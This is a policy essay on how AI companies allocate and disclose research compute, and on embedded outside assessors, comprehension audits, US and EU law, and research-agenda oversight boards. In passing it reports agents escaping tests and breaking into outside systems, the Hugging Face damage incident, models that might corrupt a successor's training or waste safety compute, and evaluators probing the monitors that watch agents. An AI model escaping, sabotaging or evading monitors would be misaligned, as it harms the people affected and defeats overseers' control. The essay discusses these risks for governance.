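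Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the side of counting too much work as capabilities research. They want a definition that governments could use to limit such research, and a company under that limit would have a strong reason to relabel its capabilities research as something else. But they reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because they want companies to be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety.

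A strict definition suits a limit, but it would understate safety work in a public report. It could also discourage research that helps with both. Companies could partly avoid these problems by reporting mixed work as a separate category, which readers could add to whichever side they thought right.

A falling share can also hide a growing total. Suppose the company quadruples its R&D compute to 400 units in a year, as Anthropic's recent growth would suggest, and gives safety 16 of them. Safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, but its researchers get 2.7 times as much compute. Readers need the amount to judge whether those researchers can run their experiments, though the share is probably more useful for judging whether safety is keeping up with capabilities.

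### What OpenAI and Google publish, and what outsiders estimate

Pistillo and colleagues write that companies disclose information about their automated research "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". OpenAI's main published measure, the ratio of agents' working time to people's, can't show what the agents worked on. Pistillo and colleagues add that such measures will soon stop being informative, because agents produce so much that the human share will look tiny no matter who makes the decisions.

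OpenAI's account of the week after it restricted work on Astra does reveal something about allocation, because a 17.2% rise in compute for other models offset about 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra. If Astra had A units before the restriction and the other models had B, then

0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of that compute before the restriction. This covers one type of training in one company, but it shows that outsiders can sometimes recover an allocation from percentage changes alone.

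Google discloses less. It has reported that AI generates half of its new code, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite, but the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to Google's research agenda. Alphabet's recent annual accounts group the cost of developing its general AI models with corporate costs such as legal work and philanthropy, so readers can't tell how much went to AI research, let alone to which kinds.

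Outsiders can estimate the split between research and customers somewhat better, because spending appears in accounts and press reports. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute combines research, training and service to customers. An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), tried to separate R&D from service to customers. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to running models for customers. Only a minority of the R&D compute went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments and to training that the public never saw directly.

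By that estimate, OpenAI's executives and researchers decided how to use about 70% of its compute, and customers decided how to use the rest. The split has probably changed since, because OpenAI's sales have grown a lot. Estimates from financial data also can't divide the research portion by purpose, since a chip costs the same whether it runs a safety experiment or a test of a new coding model.

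Better figures would also help settle other disputes. To estimate how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra experiments, Tadepalli had to assume how fast the company's compute for experiments grew. Regularly published figures would replace that assumption with data and help governments decide whether limits on R&D compute would slow AI progress as much as Tadepalli's argument implies.

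### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's promise to Jan Leike's superalignment team shows how little a percentage can mean without regular reporting. In July 2023, the company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is much less than the fifth of all its computing power that many people remember. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by then and used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the following four years (made-up figures). It would owe the team 20 units, or 0.5% of the 4,000 it used. A fifth of the total would have been 800 units.

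The pledge also set no schedule. OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and all 20 units in the fourth without breaking the pledge. A team that asked for chips in the first year and didn't get them had no published figure to cite.

Leike resigned in May 2024. The team's other leader, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's compute had never come close to 20%. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits Leike's public complaint about struggling for compute. On a literal reading of the pledge, OpenAI might have kept it by 2027, but outsiders will never know because OpenAI published no running total and the team no longer exists.

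A better pledge would have specified the total, the period and which work counted. It would also have committed OpenAI to reporting its progress to someone who could check it. If OpenAI had reported quarterly, the team's shortage of chips might have become public before its leaders resigned.

### What METR could check and publish

By 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, had received extensive private data for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence, with the stated aim of protecting confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

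METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether a finding depended heavily on the missing information. It published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

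METR never carried out its planned check of safety compute, the check most relevant to research allocation. The public therefore still has only Anthropic's word for the 6% figure, even after the most extensive outside assessment of an AI company so far. The missing check isn't evidence that the figure is wrong, since people drop parts of large projects for many ordinary reasons. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run.

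METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

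The public wording was arguably accurate but left out the most important uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A summary of research allocation could have the same weakness. For example, "Safety receives at least 5% of our compute" would be true whether the company's best estimate was 5.1% or 15%.

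### Proposed measures

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, including researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed 14 measures of automated AI research. Several directly concern allocation, including the number of researchers on each team and the distribution of compute among research activities. The compute distribution could reveal a shift towards running agents inside the company.

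A third measure is compute's share of all R&D spending. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs has a share of 80%. If the share rises to 90%, agents may be replacing people, or chips may have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues consider this measure relatively easy to calculate because companies already keep the accounts.

Their proposed survey on major decisions may be the most useful for finding out who really sets the agenda. Whenever a company launched a large training run or divided compute among teams, the people involved would report what AI had contributed, such as whether an AI system had generated the options they chose from or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. This would record the influence that agents gain by making proposals, which a list of who approved what would not show. However, the answers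 would be subjective, and staff might play down how much they had relied on AI. The trial with Claude Code suggests that people may also fail to notice an agent's influence.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the resources that agents can use to pursue their own research directions. Companies would report how much experiment compute agents can allocate without human approval, and whether agents can access training runs and sets of tests. These are limits on what agents could do, so a company can report them before any agent has used its full allowance.

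The proposals differ more in their measures than in who would receive the information. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, and that independent researchers estimate what they can from public sources. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a common standard. Companies would then report to the government in confidence, publish what they could, and let outsiders check both.

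Dean and Larsen describe the process in the most detail. A company would log every computing job, including its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any agent that started it. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the errors, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. An auditor would check the results. Because the logs would identify the jobs that agents had started, they could also show how much compute agents were directing.

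Existing law covers little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but as passed it doesn't require them to report how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute figures in those frameworks at first and moving them to financial disclosures or another channel with heavier penalties as soon as possible. The California law's penalties are weak. A violation costs at most $1 million, about what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the summer of 2026.

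### Helping rivals

Anthropic's reason for its redactions is serious. If a company published compute by line of research, a competitor could see which new method was using the most chips and adopt it without repeating the failures that led to it. People who have no stake in the company but want AI progress to slow down would also worry, since disclosure that speeds up every follower could make the race faster.

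The argument is much weaker for broad categories. Knowing that Anthropic spends 6% of its R&D compute on safety doesn't help a competitor train a better model, and Anthropic evidently saw little risk in publishing the figure. Companies could protect somewhat more detailed information by delaying its release. A list of last year's priorities might still show a regulator how an agenda had changed, but much of it would be too old to help a competitor.

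Publishing industry-wide totals keeps each company's figures private only if enough companies report. If two companies report and a regulator publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With five, each learns only the combined figure for the other four. Totals also prevent the public from distinguishing a company that gives safety 1% of its research capacity from one that gives it 15%.

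Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of these problems but create a different risk. A government that knows every company's research agenda can use that knowledge for its own purposes, including pressuring a company it dislikes.

Companies that want a coordinated slowdown have a reason to accept some loss of secrecy. In the earlier example, the two companies' two-year agreement held only if they could catch cheating within a year. Honest reports every two weeks would easily meet that deadline, and might be fast enough even if automated researchers could gain a decisive lead within a few months.

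### Gaming the categories

Once a number matters, companies will try to improve it, and relabeling work is easier than reallocating chips. A company could rename its reliability work, as in the example of the 100 units, or have another firm run some of its capabilities research so that the compute never appears in its own logs. Dean and Larsen consider both among the most worrying possibilities because they can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

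Random samples make relabelling riskier. Suppose an auditor looks at 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of that compute is mislabelled, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is about 45%, but it rises to 97% over six reports, or about three months, with a sample of the same size each time. This assumes that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project on sight, and a well-written description of a mixed project could fool many auditors.

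Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't withstand strong pressure to cheat. With additional safeguards, they expect to limit the error to around 6%. That would be good enough for their main purpose of verifying a large cut in capabilities research, such as from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. But if the error were anywhere near six percentage points, the method would be far too imprecise to check a safety share of 6%. Auditors could probably verify a slowdown before they could verify most claims about how much compute goes to safety.

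Even a correct label doesn't show whether the research is any good. A company required to spend a tenth of its compute on safety could meet the target by running large, pointless experiments. Pistillo and colleagues worry that AI agents with the wrong goals could deliberately approve safety experiments that waste resources. The reported share would stay the same or even rise. To find the problem, somebody would have to examine the results and judge whether anyone had learned anything from them.

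### From information to restraint

A company can disclose its research agenda without changing it. Anthropic has supported state transparency laws, but it argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough because AI is advancing so quickly, and that governments need to play a bigger part. Most customers choose a model for its price and quality, so a company that disclosed devoting little of its research capacity to safety probably wouldn't lose many sales.

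Disclosure has more effect when it informs people who already have some power. If safety's share of compute halved, OpenAI's safety committee might ask management why, and staff could compare the published figure with what they saw at work. Dean and Larsen expect that formal reports, signed every two weeks, would also lead chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully, including what the agents are doing, because they would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

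A government could also attach consequences to the figures in advance. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to create severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, or making automated research safer. The company could keep using all of its chips, so it would lose less than in a shutdown and might resist the rule less.

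Anthropic discussed two simpler rules alongside its own figures, according to EconoTimes. One would reserve some compute for safety work, and the other would limit the share available to AI research agents. Either would give executives less discretion but still let them choose individual projects. A 10% reserve, for example, would have required Anthropic to move another 4% of its R&D compute to safety in July, or to persuade an auditor that some of its reliability work already counted.

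## Outside assessors, oversight boards and regulators

A company that publishes its research allocation can still ignore every complaint about it. Whether outsiders can do more than complain depends on their powers. Ranked roughly from weakest to strongest, these are the powers to see what the company is doing, publish what they have seen, delay a step, forbid it, and direct the company to do something else.

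If a company were about to adopt a model design that people can't easily monitor, an outsider who can only see the company's plans would know about it, and one who can also publish could warn everyone else. An outsider who can delay could hold up the first large training run until the company had answered some questions. One who can forbid could end the project, but the company would still choose what to do with the freed chips. Only an outsider who can direct the company's work could make it use those chips for better monitoring.

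A regulator can have a later power on this list without having the earlier ones. For example, it might be able to block a product even though the law forbids it to publish what it learned.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Severe risks can appear while a company is still using a model internally, for example if the model tries to corrupt its successor's training. Many risks also depend on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its agents.

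Outside evaluators have gained more access to AI companies' internal information and systems. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later updates from METR describe two three-week exercises in which evaluators attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. The evaluators found new weaknesses at both companies.

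Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This made the team's members embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

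METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

This improves on the terms of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic could still conceal a lot under the category for architectures. If it adopted a design that was hard to monitor, METR might be allowed to say that it was worried but not what it was worried about.

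OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on 12 September. But the four agreements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, give less access. The table compares these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Redactions in predefined categories |
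| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Redactions of confidential information; claims based on talks with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay |
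| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions of non-public information; no results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes several of these terms. Mowshowitz considers the four groups credible and the questions valuable, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

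Limits on how assessors talk to employees may matter as much as limits on what they publish. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who remembers OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October might avoid contact altogether. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

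Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but nothing it learns about that model can appear in the public report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

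The outside assessor's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release and the findings would give it some information that management hadn't selected.

For outside assessors, depending on AI companies for pay is a smaller problem than depending on them for access. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR relies on donations but receives access and computing credits from AI companies. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to admit these groups, so either company can end an arrangement by declining to renew it. The first renewals at OpenAI will come up soon, since Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes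 a four-month pilot there.

METR has so far been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic, although an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill could become timid. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

### Why METR isn't a bank examiner

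Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt in one way, because an examiner based at the bank can watch ordinary work, while a visitor mostly sees what the bank has prepared.

A bank can't send its examiners home or redact their reports. The examiners' agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice and can remove its officers. METR can observe and publish, but it can't delay anything.

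Bank examiners also have more standards to measure against, such as a legal minimum for a bank's capital, whereas nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science therefore does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Companies rarely make claims about risk that are structured enough for anyone to confirm or refute. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

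METR has one advantage over American bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. The law keeps most of the examiners' findings confidential, so depositors can't act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the power to act, but they acted too slowly, and the public didn't know about the warnings. Publication backed by a power to delay would have helped, but neither METR nor a bank examiner has both.

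### Testing whether people still understand the research

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a comprehension audit that would give outside auditors a limited power to delay. The audit would examine the people responsible for a piece of research rather than the resulting model.

The auditors pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study the records without telling the people involved. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The people responsible explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and what alternatives they weighed. They can't use AI to produce their answers, and understanding they gained after finishing the work doesn't count.

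Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field can do that reliably.

After a failure, the company must pause development of the contribution and all internal and external use of any system that depends on it until the people responsible have fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authorization to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, and its members face no personal penalty.

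The auditors would be measuring what Aghion and Tirole call E, the chance that the people who approve a project know what it is worth. The audits might also raise E, since people tend to check automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for it.

A few audits could detect a widespread problem. If 25% of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. But a small number of audits would reveal less about how common failures are. Seventeen audits would find about four failures on average if the true rate were 25% and about two if it were 10%, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

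There is suggestive evidence that people are losing track of the work. Bodkin and colleagues examined code reviews for 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for code without them. The similar falls suggest that reviewers were short of time whether or not the code was written with AI, although some of the code without traces probably was too. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use and came from people rather than automated accounts.

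A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provides better evidence of a mechanism. Programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood the library less well than those who didn't, and on average weren't much faster.

None of this comes from inside a frontier AI company. There is a reasonable case that companies need something like a comprehension audit, but no company has tried one, so there is no evidence yet that this version works. Companies could weaken the audits under competitive pressure, and the few qualified auditors would depend on the small number of companies that give them access.

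Comprehension audits come closer than most outside checks to examining what a company chooses to research. The auditors would see how the company allocates its research compute and ask why a team made its research decisions. But they would grade the team on how well it understands its work, so a team that could explain every detail of a pointless or harmful project would get the same grade as one that could explain every detail of its work on a vaccine.

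### What the law requires for internal models

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

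Those standards will largely determine how far the Accord applies to internal deployment. OpenAI counts its four agreements towards its commitments, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly correct. If so, a company can comply through a few short pilots whose scope it has approved. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that companies shouldn't do this, and cites OpenAI's dismissals as a reason.

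State laws are binding but require little. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. They must publish a framework, regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their internal risk assessments, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. State officials can see some of what happens inside a company, but the law doesn't let them stop it.

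New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced the ban with duties much like California's, though companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. Under its original text, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and developers that volunteered for certification would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Companies usually face lawsuits over products, so the bill gave them less reason to certify a model they never released. The exception would be a company whose internal agents damaged somebody else's property, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

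### The European research exemption

The European Union's AI Act has much stronger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) explains that it is an open question whether any of this applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

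The Act covers companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. American companies run many of their agents outside the EU, but they may still fall under the Act if people in the EU use the output. That output could arguably include a European product that the agents helped to build.

Two exemptions complicate this. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

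Agents that build a company's next commercial model serve a commercial purpose as well, even if the company argues that they only do research. If it argues that everything they produce before a product launch is development, the exemption may still cover only the unfinished model and not the finished one doing the work. A company that has run 30,000 agents for months has arguably put them into service, even if no customer can buy them. A recital to the Act also suggests that a model can escape the rules when a company uses it purely for internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Writing the next product's code looks fairly essential to that product, so the agents may not qualify.

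The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption in Article 2(8) protected the tests in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real computers. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to escape.

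On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A decision could settle part of the dispute. Even under a broad reading of the Act, an order restricting sales would not affect a model that isn't for sale, so fines would matter more.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

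Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but would do little about models kept for internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These evaluators would be much more like bank examiners than METR is, because the company couldn't decline to renew them. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and the share of Anthropic's research and development led by agents rose from about 1% to 26% in six months.

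Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Danger and direction

Nearly all of these rules concern whether a system or activity is dangerous. Outsiders with formal powers rarely get to ask whether a company is researching the right things. A company could therefore assign all its agents to improving advertising, neglect everything the public needs, and still comply with every rule.

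| Arrangement | Strongest power | Influence over what gets researched |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Publish, within limits | They could report on it if their scope covered it |
| Comprehension audits (proposed) | Delay | They would test whether people understand their choices |
| White House Accord | See, through auditors whom companies hire | Little, unless the coming standards cover it |
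| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | See, and publish in part | Almost none |
| EU AI Act | Forbid sales, and fine | Indirect, by making some risks expensive |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts (proposed) | Forbid | Indirect, by blocking some results |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Forbid | It could slow capabilities research as a whole |
| Genesis Mission | Direct | Officials choose the topics for projects they fund |

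American rules for research on human subjects explicitly make the same distinction. A research ethics committee can refuse a study that puts its participants at too much risk, and the university can't overrule it. But the committee is not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. The scientists and their funders decide the purpose of the research.

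This division makes sense because people who disagree about what science is for can often agree that a study is unsafe, and because Polanyi's argument against central direction applies to committees as much as to executives. But it works best when many scientists and funders make separate choices, so that one can study what another neglects. If a few companies' agents came to do most research, there might be nobody left to study what those companies neglect.

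### A board for the agenda

An outside board could have a mandate to examine what a company's automated researchers work on and what they leave undone. No frontier AI company has such a board. The closest working precedent for designing one is probably Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020 and reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

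Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's recommendations on wider policy but doesn't have to follow them. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so it couldn't punish an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off the board's funding.

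Meta's Oversight Board has overruled the company many times on single posts but has had much less control over its direction. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. The board later criticised the company for making these changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. A board with the same powers over a company's research agenda could reverse a decision about one experiment, yet not be consulted before the company closed its biology programme.

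A board with real influence over the agenda would therefore need a different design. Its members should know enough science to tell a promising programme from a fashionable one, and some should come from groups that depend on the results, such as patients or people who defend hospitals against hackers. None should own shares in the company. Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members. Several outside bodies could instead appoint an agenda board's members to long, non-renewable terms, so that members had no reason to please whoever appointed them. Scientists on the board would also have to stay out of decisions about their own fields, or they might steer the company's computing power towards their own research.

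The board would need to know how much compute and how many agents went to each line of research over time, and how much of the work the agents chose for themselves. It should also see the proposals that executives rejected, since a list of approved projects doesn't show what the company decided to neglect. The Oversight Board first ran into trouble over information, when it said in 2021 that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. Members of an agenda board should be able to question researchers without a manager in the room, and to send assessors such as METR to check what they heard.

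The board would need staff to do all this. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is a lot for an evaluator, but Anthropic was spending the same amount on compute and infrastructure roughly every 16 hours that summer. The board would also need its own AI agents to read a large company's records, because if it relied on the company's models, it could inherit their blind spots. A levy on all frontier AI companies would protect the board's income better than an annual grant from the company it oversees.

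The hardest choice in designing an oversight board is how much power to give it. If the board could only publish its findings, it would have to rely on embarrassment to change decisions. A board that could only veto proposals would be as easy to steer as the three directors who voted on safety's share of compute, so it would at least need the right to demand alternatives.

An oversight board might achieve more by directing a little of a company's research than by having broad power to forbid research. Suppose the board could assign 2% of the company's R&D compute to research that it judged the company was neglecting. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If half of that went to R&D (a made-up share), the board would direct about $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised, while the executives kept control of the other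 98%. The board could also have the power to delay research whose results nobody could contest or reverse, such as work on a system for breaking into military computers.

### Capture, delay and secrecy

Overseers can come to share the views of the people they oversee. There are few leading AI companies and few groups able to assess them, and people move between the two. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors, and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which should help a little. Letting somebody other than the company choose the assessor would help more, and Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits that work this way.

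A government that chose the assessors could have its own motives. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. A regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block models would give an administration another way to apply such pressure, regardless of the law's safety provisions.

Delay can do harm even when the overseers are right. If a company has a six-month lead in one line of research, a two-month delay there would use up a third of it. The Oversight Board normally allows itself up to 90 days for a case. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, so a board working at that speed could take up to about 25 times as long to review a project as the agents took to complete it. It couldn't sensibly approve projects one by one, so it would have to set rules in advance for whole categories of research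 and delay only the few projects most likely to do lasting damage.

Publication can also be slow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix problems before publication among OpenAI's principles for outside assessors. This is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit. But hackers could not use a finding that the company neglects safety research, so delaying its publication would mostly give executives time to prepare their reply.

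Overseers also have to keep secrets, and each additional group with access is another target for spies. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A board holding the research plans of five companies would be a more attractive target than any one company. Strict secrecy would reduce that danger but leave the public unable to judge the overseers.

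The last risk is that an agenda board becomes the kind of unaccountable allocator it was meant to prevent. A dozen people who directed research at every leading company would hold more concentrated power than five competing chief executives. Using the made-up odds from the earlier example of a sole allocator, putting one board in charge of all five agendas would raise the chance of neglecting an important danger from about one in 3,000 to one in five.

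The result is different if the board can only add research. The danger would then go unstudied only if all five companies and the board missed it, which would happen about one time in 16,000. This is a strong reason to let the board direct only a small reserve of compute and to leave the rest of the agenda to people who can disagree with the board. The calculation assumes that the board thinks independently of the companies, so drawing its members, information and AI systems from the industry would remove much of the benefit.

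## Sharing command of automated researchers inside a company

Under shared command, no single person or small group could direct a large automated workforce alone or in secret. Executives would still propose the agenda and run the research, but big changes would need other people's agreement and leave a record that outsiders could inspect. This would check how executives use the compute they control, which would still be 98% of the company's total if an outside board directed 2%.

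Companies have had less need to require shared command while large projects depended on many people, any of whom might refuse. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) puts the number of people working on frontier AI research in the thousands and suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Requiring shared command would restore some of the restraint that came from needing so many people.

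### Rules on who uses which system

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), gives a detailed early proposal. It recommends that companies write internal usage policies specifying who inside the company may use a powerful model and for what. Selected staff with security clearance might get full access, while product and sales teams get limited access or none. The policies would also cover AI systems that use other AI systems, and access would narrow as models became more capable.

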